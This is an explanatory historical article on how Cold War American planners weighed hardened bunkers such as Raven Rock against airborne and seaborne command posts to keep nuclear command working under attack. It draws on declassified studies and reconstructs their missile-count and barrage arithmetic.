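# Mobile and fixed command posts in Cold War plans to survive a nuclear attack

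## What a wartime command post had to do, and three ways to keep it alive

A command post is a place or vehicle from which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to their forces. During the Cold War the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain prepared command posts that they hoped would keep working after nuclear weapons began to fall on their capitals. Some were bunkers dug deep into rock. Others were aircraft, ships or trains, and Britain planned to scatter small groups of ministers and officials around the country. The choice depended on how accurately the other side could aim, how many minutes of warning leaders could expect, and how much work a post's staff would have to do once the attack began.

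Much of the American record comes from *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a secret history that the Pentagon commissioned in 1974 and declassified in 1992. It dates the problem from the Soviet Union's acquisition of the atomic bomb in 1949 and thermonuclear weapons in 1953. After that, Washington was open to "sudden and total destruction" in wartime.

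Under American law and custom, only the president, or one of a short list of legal successors, could order the use of nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these people worked in Washington, as did the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. An enemy could therefore hope to paralyse the bombers and missiles by killing the few people with the authority to release them. In 1960 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a body of analysts inside the Pentagon, judged that the Soviet Union could not gain as much with so few weapons by attacking any other set of American targets.

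### From hours of warning to minutes

Evacuating the capital made some sense while the threat came from bombers. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across northern Canada, was expected to give several hours' notice, and air defence commanders felt certain of getting it, according to Sturm's *The Air Force and the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, 1961-1965* (1966). Raven Rock, the underground alternate Pentagon near Fort Ritchie, Maryland, was 50 miles away, or half an hour by helicopter. With three hours' warning, a president could in principle get there, although officials spent the whole decade arguing over who would go and what event would trigger the move.

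In 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The United States responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, three large radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain, the first of which began work in September 1960. Planners expected the system to give 15 to 25 minutes of warning and came to count on 15. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and later its land-based missiles, had allowed itself 45 days to go to war, but by the early 1960s it was working to 15 minutes.

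The president had to share those minutes with everyone else in the chain of command. The Evaluation Group estimated that he could confidently expect between zero and about 15 minutes to make a decision. The upper figure depended on every radar, telephone line and procedure working perfectly, and on the enemy making no effective use of sabotage or submarine missiles.

Submarine attacks were harder to warn of because submarines could fire from off the American coast, on paths that the northern radars did not cover. The first Soviet missile submarines each carried three missiles with a range of about 350 miles and had to surface to fire them. Later ones could fire from under water and from farther out. A set of coastal radars, which worked only partly until 1971, gave three to seven minutes' notice, depending on where the submarine was. Wainstein and colleagues cite a 1968 study by the Evaluation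 Group which found that the Soviet Union could, with high confidence, kill the president, the vice president and 14 further successors within five or six minutes of the first launch. The first infrared satellite went into service in 1971. These satellites could detect a missile as it left the ground, which stretched the warning of an intercontinental attack to perhaps 27 minutes, but a missile from a nearby submarine had too short a flight to allow that much warning.

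There was also no guarantee that anyone would believe a warning. On 5 October 1960 the new Greenland radar picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported them as a possible missile attack. Officers treated the alarm as false, partly because the computers had predicted no points of impact. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, doubted that the country would launch its missiles without "definite proof" of an attack, and the only such proof might be explosions on American soil. If he was right, a command post would be of little use unless it could keep working after the first warhead landed.

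### The small task during an attack

The work of a command post falls into three periods, and they differ greatly in how many people and how much equipment they require.

Before an attack, leaders manage a crisis by following the movements of their own forces and the enemy's, consulting diplomats and intelligence officers, and talking to allies and perhaps to the enemy. This is the usual work of government done faster, and it involves thousands of people in many agencies.

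During an attack, a command post had only three essential tasks. Someone with authority had to decide whether the situation warranted retaliation and choose a response from a set of existing plans. His staff then had to send a short coded message to the forces. The message could be short because the planning was already done. The American war plan of 1961 laid down the target, timing and tactics of each strike in minute detail, and no one could stop an authentic order once it had gone out. A small team with good radios could manage all three tasks, and Wainstein and colleagues note that the people and equipment would fit into a modern vehicle. The Evaluation Group had similarly concluded in 1960 that ships or trains, and possibly something smaller, could carry what was needed during an attack, though not what was needed before one.

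After an attack, leaders also have to find out what the country has lost, which of their forces remain, and what their own strikes have hit, and then decide whether to strike again or negotiate. Much of the information they need has to come from outside the post, over whatever communications survive.

The case for a vehicle therefore depended on keeping the middle task small, but the Kennedy administration, which took office in January 1961, wanted to enlarge it. According to Sturm, the new officials thought that earlier planners had given the president the means to answer a surprise nuclear attack and little else. They wanted a "controlled response", in which he could hold some forces back, spare cities, and go on directing the war until it ended. To do that, he would have to know within minutes whether an attack was large or small, deliberate or accidental, and aimed at cities or at missile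 sites. Such a decision needs analysts, computers and a lot of incoming information. The Pentagon command centre took up about 7,000 square feet in 1962 and about 21,000 by 1965, while the converted tanker that served as a command aircraft had about 900.

Planners never resolved the conflict between survival and capability. A government review in late 1969 concluded that no command post was both likely to survive and capable of running a limited nuclear war. The argument for mobile command posts still held for the simplest order, which was to carry out a prepared plan.

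### Three ways to survive

Hardening means protecting a fixed site against blast by burying and reinforcing it. Engineers measure it by the overpressure, the extra air pressure of the blast wave, that the site can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). The bomb shelter in the White House basement was rated at 70 psi. A weapon destroys a target only within a certain distance, the lethal radius, and hardening shortens that distance. Survival also depends on the missile's accuracy, usually stated as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads land. A bunker has a fair chance against a single warhead when the CEP is well above the lethal radius. An attacker can overcome this with a more powerful warhead, a more accurate missile, or several missiles instead of one, and in the 1960s American planners expected the Soviet Union to have all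 of these. The bunker cannot move to avoid an attack, but its great advantage is that it can hold a large staff, their files and their machines in some comfort.

A mobile command post survives by being somewhere other than where the attacker aims. Accuracy doesn't help the attacker unless he knows where the target will be when the weapon arrives. The location uncertainty is the area in which the target could be by then, given when it was last seen. Suppose the last sighting is half an hour old when the warhead lands. An aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour could be anywhere within 250 miles of that sighting, an area of some 196,000 square miles. For a ship at 30 miles an hour, the radius is 15 miles and the area about 700 square miles. The area grows with the square of both the speed and the time. An attacker who cannot narrow it down has to try a barrage attack, covering the whole area with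 explosions.

Mobile command posts have less room than fixed ones, can carry less weight, and can't work as long without outside supply. They are also fragile, and an enemy who can follow one continuously always knows where it is. The Air Force objected that Soviet submarines and trawlers could shadow the Navy's planned command ship in this way. An aircraft is a fixed, unprotected target until it takes off, so it needs enough warning to get into the air.

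Dispersal means splitting a command into several separated groups so that one strike cannot destroy them all. The attacker has to find every group and hit them all at nearly the same time, since any group he misses may be able to give the order. This works only if the groups do not share a weakness. The Evaluation Group saw little benefit in passing command from one vulnerable headquarters to another, because the Soviet Union could cover a few more targets at little cost. Scattered groups also have to know who is in charge. Around 1960 the president's legal successors had a telephone number to call if they believed he was dead or disabled, but it connected them to the Pentagon war room, which the same explosion might well have destroyed.

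### The American system of 1962

American planners ended up combining all three. In February 1962 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, approved a National Military Command System with four parts:

- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which had a staff on duty around the clock and no protection against blast;
- Raven Rock, which was underground and hardened;
- the National Emergency Command Post Afloat, a converted cruiser that a second ship joined in 1963;
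- the National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP), a small group of converted tanker aircraft that stood ready to take off with the president.

Each of the four command posts was to receive the same essential information and keep in touch with the others, so that any of them could take over. The Joint Chiefs hoped for a command that an enemy could not interrupt. Wainstein and colleagues judge that none of the four was invulnerable, but that together they raised the number of weapons an attacker would need and lowered his confidence of success. They see a reasonable chance that at least one would have survived even a deliberate attempt to destroy them all.

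The president was the weak point, because a post with no one aboard who could lawfully give the order could only relay messages. A president without a post was hardly better off. General Power said of a commander without communications, "All I command is my desk". Presidents had stayed in Washington through every crisis so far, including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the trip to any of the three alternates could easily take longer than the warning time before a missile attack.

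### Seven criteria

In February 1964 the Pentagon began a study of how its command centres should support the president. A year later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1965) reviewed the results in a memorandum to McNamara and drew seven criteria from them for judging an alternate command post.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Survivability | The chance that the post still works after an attack |
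| Accessibility | How quickly and reliably leaders can reach it |
| Endurance | How long it can work without outside supply |
| Staff support | The advisers and specialists it can hold |
| Communications support | Its links to the forces, to Washington and to other posts |
| Flexibility | The range of crises and decisions it can handle |
| Cost | The money needed to build and run it |

The study gave most weight to survivability and accessibility, and called for several posts of similar capability. None of the existing alternates did well on every criterion. The Department of Defense concluded that the command aircraft lacked sufficient staff, communications and endurance, and that Raven Rock was too easy to destroy. The ships came closer to what the department wanted. The Joint Chiefs accepted the criteria but disputed the verdict on Raven Rock, where a president could have his military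 advisers and their staffs with him.

Survivability is the most important of the seven requirements and the hardest to define. Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, points out that some parts of a command system need to work only in peacetime, others through a conventional war, and others during or after a nuclear exchange. Officials readily agreed that command posts should survive, but found it much harder to agree on which ones, through what kind of war, and who should pay.

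Getting the president to a protected command post was also difficult, because he had good reasons to stay where he was. The Joint Chiefs concluded from the study that he would move during a crisis only if he could manage it as well from the post as from the Cabinet Room. They expected any arrangement to give him or his successors only marginal protection if an attack came without warning in a time of international calm.

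## The 1960 Pentagon study that preferred mobility to hardening

In 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) to compare the bombers and missiles that the United States planned to have between 1964 and 1967. Most of the resulting study, WSEG Report 50, deals with the accuracy and cost of each weapon and its chance of surviving a Soviet attack. Enclosure C covers the chain of command above the weapons. It found that every weapon in the force could still survive after the people with the authority to order its use had been killed.

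The group issued Enclosure C in September 1960, about two months before the main report, and Wainstein and colleagues reprint long extracts from it. A summary of the whole report went to McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, with a covering note from the group's executive secretary, Col. Chapla (1961, *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31*).

### Fourteen installations

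The analysts assumed that only ballistic missiles would arrive in the first wave, and that the Soviet Union would aim some of them at the president, the high command and their communications. The Soviet Union would have to destroy 14 installations to eliminate the whole command of the nuclear forces, from the president down to the regional commanders and their designated successors. About 35 intercontinental missiles of the kind expected by the mid-1960s would give it a better than 90 percent chance of doing so.

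Including the high command in a general attack on American nuclear forces would take even fewer extra missiles. Eight of the 14 sites stood beside bomber bases or other strategic targets that the attacker would be hitting anyway, and two of the remaining six stood beside each other. The attacker would therefore need only five more aiming points and between 7 and 11 more missiles.

Top-level decisions could come from only five places: the White House, the Joint War Room in the Pentagon, the president's retreat at Camp David, Raven Rock, and High Point, the shelter in the Blue Ridge Mountains for civilian agencies. A table in Enclosure C lists how many missiles would be needed to destroy them. The analysts assumed that each missile had an 8-megaton warhead and a 70 percent chance of working, and that the attacker could not replace missiles that failed. They required at least a 90 percent chance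 of destruction. The total was 43 missiles if their CEP was 2 nautical miles, 15 if it was 1 mile, and 9 if it was half a mile.

An attack that small might not trigger a warning. According to the summary that Chapla forwarded, the new missile warning radars could be relied on only for attacks above a threshold that varied from 2 to 15 missiles, and destroying the top command might take fewer missiles than that.

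### The arithmetic of a fixed target

The table gives results without the working, but a standard formula reproduces them. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a set of teaching notes from the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the chance that a single accurately aimed warhead destroys its target as

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where R is the lethal radius. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is one half. If it is twice the CEP, the chance is 94 percent. Analysts still work in these terms: Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, used single-shot kill probabilities to judge whether accurate non-nuclear weapons could destroy silos in the United States, Russia and China.

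The next step is to multiply P by the missile's reliability, here 0.7, because some missiles fail. The target's chance of surviving n missiles is then (1 − 0.7P)^n, and the attacker adds missiles until this chance is 10 percent or less.

If an 8-megaton warhead would destroy Camp David from 1.15 nautical miles away, then with a CEP of 2 miles, P is about 0.20 and each missile launched has a 14 percent chance of destroying it, so the attacker needs 15. With a CEP of 1 mile, each missile has a 42 percent chance and the attacker needs 5. With a CEP of half a mile, the chance is 68 percent. Two missiles would leave the target a 10.1 percent chance of surviving, just over the limit, so the attacker needs 3. These are the figures in Enclosure C.

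The lethal radii in the table below are a reconstruction, chosen to fit the group's results. The numbers of missiles are the group's own.

| Site | Lethal radius, reconstructed (nautical miles) | Missiles at CEP 2 | Missiles at CEP 1 | Missiles at CEP 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Joint War Room | 1.3 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Camp David | 1.15 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Raven Rock | 1.9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
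| High Point | 1.45 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| All sites | | 43 | 15 | 9 |

A single radius per row reproduces all three figures in that row, which suggests that the group used this method or one very close to it. Washburn's approximate formula for blast damage also supports the table. The White House shelter was rated at 70 psi, and the formula puts the lethal radius of an 8-megaton weapon against such a target at 1.34 miles, close to the table's 1.3.

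The analysts judged Raven Rock the easiest of the sites to knock out, although it was underground, possibly because they counted a post as lost once it could no longer send orders. They observed that the first weapon to land would often destroy an installation's communications, whatever happened to the people inside.

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power in these calculations. By Washburn's measure, doubling the yield of every warhead makes an arsenal 1.6 times as effective against hard targets, while halving every CEP makes it four times as effective. The totals in the table fall less steeply than that because some missiles fail. When 3 in 10 fail, the attacker needs two for each site even with perfect aim.

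Under the same blast formula, a site has to withstand about 6.3 times as much overpressure to offset each halving of the CEP. A 70-psi shelter that takes 12 missiles to destroy at a CEP of 2 miles would have to be rebuilt to about 440 psi to still require 12 missiles at 1 mile, and to about 2,800 psi at half a mile. A single improvement in guidance helps the attacker against every site, so the defender has to add rock and steel at all of them.

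These figures probably make the attack look a little easier than it would have been. The formula treats each miss as independent of the others, and according to a note to the summary, the group treated mapping errors as negligible. If Soviet maps had put Raven Rock half a mile from its true position, every missile aimed at it would have been off by that same half mile, and sending more of them would have helped less than the formula implies. Still, the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion, because the Soviet Union could have committed 43 missiles about as easily as 15 if they would destroy the whole American command.

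### More posts of the same kind

The group thought that building more command posts would help little, because "one of four is little more likely to survive" than one of one. An attacker with a 90 percent chance against each of four separate posts has only a 66 percent chance of destroying all of them. But on the reconstructed figures, with a CEP of 1 mile, he could restore a 90 percent chance of destroying every site in the table by using about 20 missiles instead of 15.

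Because of this arithmetic, the group doubted plans to pass command from one vulnerable headquarters to another. The analysts also had little confidence in any alternate post without a permanent staff of sufficient rank. Raven Rock and High Point did not normally have such a staff in 1960, so an attacker who struck without warning might have been able to leave them alone.

The same report did favour burying missiles in many circumstances. The larger the force the United States wanted to have left after an attack, the stronger the case for Minuteman missiles in fixed silos, while a larger Soviet force strengthened the case for missiles on trains or submarines. An attacker gains little by using five missiles to destroy a silo that holds one missile when there are hundreds more, but a great deal by using five to destroy a bunker that controls all the silos. Enclosure C therefore limited its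 verdict against hardening to "a small number of fixed command centers". It found that hardening could not offer high confidence of survival, whereas mobility could.

### The arithmetic of a moving target

Against a moving command post the attacker faces a different sum, because he has to cover the whole area of location uncertainty. As a first estimate, the number of weapons he needs is that area divided by the area that one weapon destroys:

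N = π(speed × time)² / πR² = (speed × time / R)²

If an aircraft flies at 450 knots and a nuclear explosion can destroy it from 5 nautical miles away, the number of weapons an attacker needs depends on how recently he saw it. If he last saw it 30 minutes before impact, it could be up to 225 nautical miles from that point, and he needs (225/5)², or 2,025, weapons to cover that area. If he saw it one minute before impact, it could be up to 7.5 nautical miles away, and he needs 2.25 weapons, rounded up to three. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from the group's report. The table uses the same 5-mile lethal radius for a ship, which favors the attacker because a warship is sturdier than an aircraft in flight.

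| Target | Age of the last sighting at impact | Radius of uncertainty (nautical miles) | Weapons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at 450 knots | 30 minutes | 225 | 2,025 |
| Aircraft at 450 knots | 5 minutes | 37.5 | 57 |
| Aircraft at 450 knots | 1 minute | 7.5 | 3 |
| Ship at 30 knots | 6 hours | 180 | 1,296 |
| Ship at 30 knots | 30 minutes | 15 | 9 |

These figures are all minimums. Circles cannot cover an area without overlapping, so even a perfect pattern would take about a fifth more weapons in the large cases, and five instead of three in the smallest. If the weapons fell at random over the area, 2,025 of them would have only a 63 percent chance of catching the aircraft, according to Washburn's formula for scattered shots, and a 90 percent chance would require about 4,700. Unreliable missiles would raise the number further.

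This formula does not include the CEP. Cutting the miss distance of Soviet missiles from 2 miles to half a mile would have reduced the number needed against the five fixed sites from 43 to 9, but the number needed against the aircraft would have stayed at 2,025. A bigger warhead does help against a moving target because it destroys a larger area. Washburn notes that in the mid-1970s the Soviet arsenal was ahead of the American one in total lethal area but well behind it in its power to destroy hard points. By that comparison, the Soviet force was relatively better suited to a barrage than to precise attack, though using thousands of weapons against one aircraft would still have been absurd.

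Mobility protects a command post better than hardening only while the attacker's information about its position is old. With five weapons, the number needed to destroy Camp David at a CEP of 1 mile, he could cover a circle about 11 miles in radius. An aircraft flies that far in 90 seconds and a ship sails it in 22 minutes. If the weapons land within that time of his last sighting, the moving post is no harder to destroy than the fixed one.

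Unless the attacker can correct a missile's aim in flight, even a sighting made at launch is about half an hour old when an intercontinental missile arrives. An aircraft is perfectly safe from such a shot. A ship is only moderately safe, and one within six minutes' flight of a submarine's missiles is hardly safe at all, since it moves 3 miles in that time. Trains are less safe than their speed suggests because they cannot leave the track. On a single line, the stretch the attacker must cover grows in proportion to the time since the last sighting, while the area that could hold a ship or aircraft grows with the square of that time.

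The Evaluation Group recommended "vehicles of the general nature of ships or trains", and its confidence in them depended on the Soviet Union losing track of them for hours at a time. That was a reasonable assumption in 1960. The summary forwarded by Chapla expressed doubt about sending aircraft to hunt for movable targets, because the search would take so long and good enough sensors would be hard to develop. For the Polaris missile submarines, the analysts identified the danger as "prolonged shadowing", in which an enemy follows the vessel in peacetime and destroys it when war begins. They thought the submarines were relatively invulnerable to this unless Soviet anti-submarine forces improved greatly. Surface ships were more exposed, and satellites and other sensors have since made it harder to assume that an enemy's information about the location of anything moving in the open is out of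 date.

### The Winter Study

A second group, which started from a different question, reached a similar preference in the same month. The Air Force set up the Winter Study Group in January 1960 to examine all of its existing and planned command systems. About 120 people served on its panels, and Gordon Thayer, a vice president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, directed it from February. MITRE, a non-profit engineering company, helped organise the work. *The Early History of the MITRE Corporation* (Murphy, 1972) describes the group's final report of 15 September 1960 as an extended essay on war in the age of intercontinental missiles.

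The Winter Study was concerned more with how fast a command post had to work than with where to put it. The Air Force was buying computers and displays so that commanders could act in the few minutes between a warning and the first explosion. The group considered this too risky as a basis for strategy. Berger (1964), in *USAF Strategic Command and Control Systems, 1958-1963*, an official Air Force history, quotes the group's judgement that the chances of missing the warning, or of "retaliating" on a false alarm, "are too great". The group preferred a simple system that could survive an attack, since a commander who expects to be alive and in contact afterwards does not need to make a snap decision. Hardening or mobility could protect the forces under such a strategy. For command, the group proposed linking the fixed posts so that each could take over from another, with a mobile centre as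 a backup.

The report was unpopular. The general who had commissioned it wanted technical fixes for particular systems, and his staff complained that they lacked the authority to carry out many of the recommendations. Its sharpest criticism was of 465L, a computerised control system for SAC. Murphy reports that SAC held a grudge against MITRE for about two years, although the company had not written the criticism.

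### The Air Force's case for hard sites

The argument over 465L was the main test of whether hardening could work for command posts. The system would have served four SAC headquarters, and the Air Force wanted to put all four underground. Murphy writes that planners dropped this idea because destroying four hardened centres would cost an enemy more than destroying one, but not enough more to justify the expense. Berger writes that Congress failed to provide the money in 1959. The Air Force tried again after September 1960, this time with its own calculations.

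Air Force headquarters calculated that the Soviet Union would need 81 nine-megaton weapons, with a CEP of 1 nautical mile, to destroy four centres hardened to several hundred psi, but only 12 missiles to destroy four soft centres. Hardening thus raised the number of weapons needed almost sevenfold. General Gordon Austin told a congressional committee in May 1961 that the hardened centres would greatly improve the odds that at least one senior SAC commander survived with a working control centre.

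The gain would have shrunk as weapons became more accurate, because the estimate holds only for a CEP of 1 mile. Berger does not give the reliability or degree of confidence behind it. If they were the same as in the Evaluation Group's table, 81 weapons is about 20 for each centre. By the formula for fixed targets, the total would then fall to 24 at a CEP of half a mile and to 12 at a quarter of a mile, the same as for centres with no hardening.

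Air Force officials admitted among themselves that even if the four centres survived, it was "very doubtful" that the landlines connecting them would. Protecting thousands of miles of ordinary telephone cable would be prohibitively expensive. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had pressed this point in November 1960, complaining that the Air Force was confusing the survival of a shelter with the survival of a working centre. It also asked whether mobile command posts might be more practical than ground facilities that a determined enemy could eliminate.

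The Evaluation Group saw the communications problem differently. It agreed that the links were vulnerable, but argued that protecting them would achieve little while the posts at either end were so easy to destroy. The two positions are compatible, because a command post is useful only if both it and some route to the forces survive, and in 1960 the United States could not count on either. The group thought that a mix of existing and possible radio methods could get an order through to the surviving forces once someone had sent it.

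The Air Force lost the argument over the four centres. In the spring of 1961 the new administration's officials concluded that 465L, even if hardened, could not be used to run a war after an attack because it depended so heavily on soft communications. They kept it for peacetime use and told the Air Force to study a separate system that would be sure to survive and would need to send only "the most elemental commands". Two of the four control centres were eventually protected to about 25 psi, and the other two were above ground and completely soft. The much deeper bunker that SAC hoped for, and its command aircraft, were part of the separate system.

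### Fixed centres backed by mobile ones

The Evaluation Group proposed a "Coupled Command System". Fixed centres much like the existing ones would be in command until war began, since no vehicle could do the work needed before an attack. One or more mobile centres, with a staff always aboard, would stay in touch with them and follow the situation. The mobile centre would take command only on conclusive evidence that an attack had put the fixed ones out of action.

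According to the summary forwarded by Chapla, this arrangement could multiply the number of weapons needed to interrupt command "by factors of several hundreds or more". The summary does not show how the analysts reached that figure, but it is consistent with the barrage formula. At a CEP of 1 mile, the fixed site at Camp David requires 5 missiles, and the aircraft last seen half an hour ago requires 2,025, about 400 times as many. The ship last seen half an hour ago requires less than twice as many as Camp David, so the claim holds only for an aircraft, or for a ship that the enemy lost track of several hours ago.

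The Air Force accepted the combination but wanted to rely mainly on hard sites, with mobile centres as a backup, whereas the Evaluation Group judged a soft mobile centre more likely to survive than a hardened fixed one. The disagreement affected budgets, but both sides agreed that an enemy should have to solve two different problems at once. In March 1961 the Joint Chiefs declared that command posts at sea and in the air were feasible.

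The hard part was staffing the mobile centre, because the group insisted that the people aboard have enough political and military authority to make the decision themselves. Someone entitled to order a nuclear war would have to live on a ship or a train, or rotate with others who had the same authority, for as long as the Cold War lasted. The analysts conceded that this might be infeasible, in which case they would fall back on an "explicit retaliatory doctrine", a response that political leaders had approved in advance and that officers would carry out once an attack reached an agreed level.

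In Enclosure C, the group considered it "dangerous in the extreme" under the conditions of 1960 to give junior commanders standing instructions of this kind, because an accident could cut them off from Washington and they could not tell it from an attack. The Joint Chiefs were more favorable to an explicit doctrine. In October 1960 they also proposed a shorter emergency chain of command that ran from the president and vice president to the Secretary of Defense and his deputy, and then to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the senior service chief. Wainstein and colleagues object that this proposal did not assure that anyone on the list would survive and made no provision for keeping the decision in political hands.

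Both the handover to a mobile centre and the fallback doctrine also depended on sensors that could reliably report a nuclear explosion. The Air Force accepted such a network, the Bomb Alarm System, in February 1961. It had three optical sensors within 11 miles of each of 97 American targets, as well as the warning radars in Greenland and Alaska. Telegraph lines connected the sensors to control centres. The system ran on the public power supply and later suffered outages and false alarms.

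## Raven Rock and the two deeper bunkers that were never built

Raven Rock was the only fixed centre the Pentagon had designed to survive an attack on Washington, and its main advantage was space. In January 1961 the Joint Chiefs planned for up to 3,000 occupants, but in May the director of their staff lowered the limit to 2,200 until engineers could enlarge the site.

Officials had competed for years for places at Raven Rock. Wainstein and colleagues explain that the Joint Chiefs regarded it as a military headquarters and expected most civilian agencies to shelter at High Point. But if the president went to Raven Rock, the people with him would shape national decisions, and the Secretary of Defense's office kept asking for more room. Late in 1960, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates wanted places for the White House and the State Department as well. The Joint Chiefs replied that military needs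 made this impossible, but Gates ordered them to provide the places anyway.

In July 1961 Raven Rock also got a permanent staff of 228, most of them in five teams that took turns travelling up from Washington. This partly answered the Evaluation Group's complaint that alternate posts had no senior officers in them, but the officer in charge was a brigadier general with no authority to order a nuclear strike.

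### A target that could not hide

By 1963 engineers had hardened Raven Rock to about 140 psi, and its occupants could work sealed inside for about 30 days. Later in the 1960s engineers raised its strength to 400 psi. Under the formulas and assumptions that reproduce the Evaluation Group's table, an attacker with 8-megaton warheads and a CEP of 1 mile would need 6 missiles against a 140-psi site and 11 against a 400-psi site. Halving the CEP would reduce the 11 missiles to 4, so that improvement in Soviet guidance would have more than cancelled the extra protection.

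The attacker would also know where to aim, since the United States could not hide a site of that size. For a time, the official plan was for the president to stay in Washington until nuclear war threatened and then fly to Raven Rock. Staff regularly rehearsed the move, but more and more of them doubted that a president would give up control of a crisis for half an hour to reach a place that a few warheads could destroy.

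In April 1972 Eberhardt Rechtin, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for telecommunications, warned against making Raven Rock too attractive. The Air Force was about to buy larger command aircraft based on the Boeing 747. He argued that if Raven Rock became much more comfortable and capable than these aircraft, leaders would go there instead, which "would guarantee suicide". The site could not survive an attack by the SS-9, a heavy Soviet intercontinental missile, and a submarine-launched missile could cut its communications. Rechtin wanted to keep Raven Rock open without making it more attractive than the aircraft.

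David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, had already ordered Raven Rock onto standby in December 1969 to save money. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued against the order in June 1970, and the site remained an alternate, though an unlikely one. According to Wainstein and colleagues, no one could bring himself to abandon it.

In February 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued for keeping Raven Rock because a president aboard an aircraft, with Washington destroyed, would need a larger staff on the ground to support him. They also valued it for the later phase of a war. Nobody could say exactly when the first phase would end, so they saw an advantage in running both from one place. These arguments assumed that Raven Rock would survive the first strikes. By the late 1960s some planners thought it might, because they expected each side in a limited nuclear war to spare the other's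 command centres.

### SAC's Deep Underground Support Center

Engineers could try to make a fixed command post survivable by building it much deeper. The Air Force took up this idea in 1961, while planning the separate wartime system for SAC that the new administration had demanded. Aircraft would send the orders, but they had no room for the people and computers needed to work out what the first strikes had hit and plan the next ones. The Air Force planned to put them in a Deep Underground Support Center.

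Berger gives the fullest account, but the digital copy of his history garbles several numbers and other accounts give different ones, so some figures here are approximate. The first plan, of October 1961, called for 20,000 square feet of working space 3,500 feet underground. It would cost either $54 million or $64 million and open in 1965. SAC had at first seemed lukewarm about going underground, but in December General Power strongly supported the centre and asked for a train to use until it was ready. By January 1962 SAC had doubled the planned floor area. The version it presented in March was meant to withstand direct hits by 100-megaton weapons and let 213 people work in complete isolation for up to 30 days. SAC wanted to dig near Pawnee City, Nebraska, about 75 miles from its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base.

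At the end of April the Air Force Council, a panel of the service's senior officers, objected that although the centre might well survive existing weapons, nobody could be sure it would survive future ones designed to penetrate the ground before exploding. The council also questioned whether the Air Force should let its response to an attack depend on a single fortified place. Building the centre deeper might protect it from new weapons for a while, but the Air Force would still depend on one site.

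An Air Force study group considered mines, ships, submarines, blimps, trucks and other alternatives. In July it recommended going ahead with the bunker, but in an existing deep mine near Cripple Creek, Colorado, to save time and money. SAC objected that Cripple Creek was several hundred miles from Offutt. A second panel ruled out Offutt itself because of underground water and chose Pawnee City. Brockway McMillan, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, calculated that the Colorado mine would save $22 million and 15 months. In November General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, chose Cripple Creek.

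The design had grown again by then. The final plan put the centre probably 4,100 feet underground, where it was supposed to withstand 200-megaton weapons that dug into the ground before exploding. Its occupants could have stayed sealed in for nine weeks. The estimated cost was probably $115 million. McNamara approved the plan in principle on 30 November 1962.

General Power's objections ended the project a few months later. In March 1963 he told McNamara of his misgivings, and McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs to hear them. Power told the Chiefs that if the country needed such a centre, it should be at Offutt, and that otherwise he would prefer aircraft that could stay in the air for a long time. The Joint Chiefs withdrew their support in April, and McNamara stopped the work on 1 May. The Air Force then studied aircraft that could fly for 72 hours at a stretch. It also studied whether SAC could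 borrow space in Cheyenne Mountain, the air defence command's bunker in Colorado. In September SAC confirmed that it saw no need for a deep bunker.

Wainstein and colleagues describe a centre much like the one in the March 1962 plan, but their cost estimate rises from under $100 million to over $200 million. Berger's figures imply about $115 million for the Colorado site and $137 million for the Nebraska one. The higher estimate may include equipment that Berger's omits, though neither history explains the difference. In both, the opening date slips from 1965 to 1969.

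They also differ on SAC's attitude. Wainstein and colleagues write that SAC chose an all-airborne system "reluctantly", whereas in Berger's account SAC's own commander got the bunker cancelled. Both could be right, because Power had wanted a bunker near his headquarters and may have preferred aircraft to a mine in Colorado once he had lost the argument over the site. If so, the cancellation is weaker evidence for mobility than it looks, since distance and delay mattered as much as survival. The council's objections would have applied at any site.

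### A bunker beneath Washington

McNamara's staff had also been considering a deep bunker for the president. In January 1962 Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, sent McNamara a memo on the four-part command system that McNamara was about to approve. Hitch considered it the best available in the near future, but he thought that in a surprise attack leaders could not count on reaching the ships and aircraft, which were the posts most likely to survive.

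Hitch proposed a Deep Underground Command Center 3,000 to 4,000 feet down, close to the Pentagon. It would withstand direct hits by powerful weapons and keep its occupants alive for about 30 days. Because an attack might come without warning, he suggested that McNamara have an office there and spend a day in it every week or two, conducting "business almost as usual".

McNamara's office made the case for the project in a draft memorandum for President Kennedy in November 1963. The War Zone's *The Pentagon’s Plan To Build A Secret Super Command Bunker* quotes it at length. McNamara's staff calculated that 6 to 10 weapons of 10 megatons each would probably destroy the fixed command posts and their communications. The president's aircraft, at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington, needed 10 to 15 minutes to take off and another 10 to get clear of a 50-megaton explosion over the base. The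 command ship was 30 to 60 minutes away by air. Planners expected too little warning to reach safety by either means.

Leaders could take a lift from their own offices and reach the new bunker's deep tunnels within 10 minutes and its command centre within 15. Its main advantage was that it was close to the president, since the ships and aircraft already offered survival to anyone who could get aboard. But 15 minutes was barely fast enough for an attack by intercontinental missiles and too slow for one by submarines close to the coast. In a submarine attack, the bunker would help only if someone with authority was already inside, so Hitch's day at the underground office was an important part of the idea.

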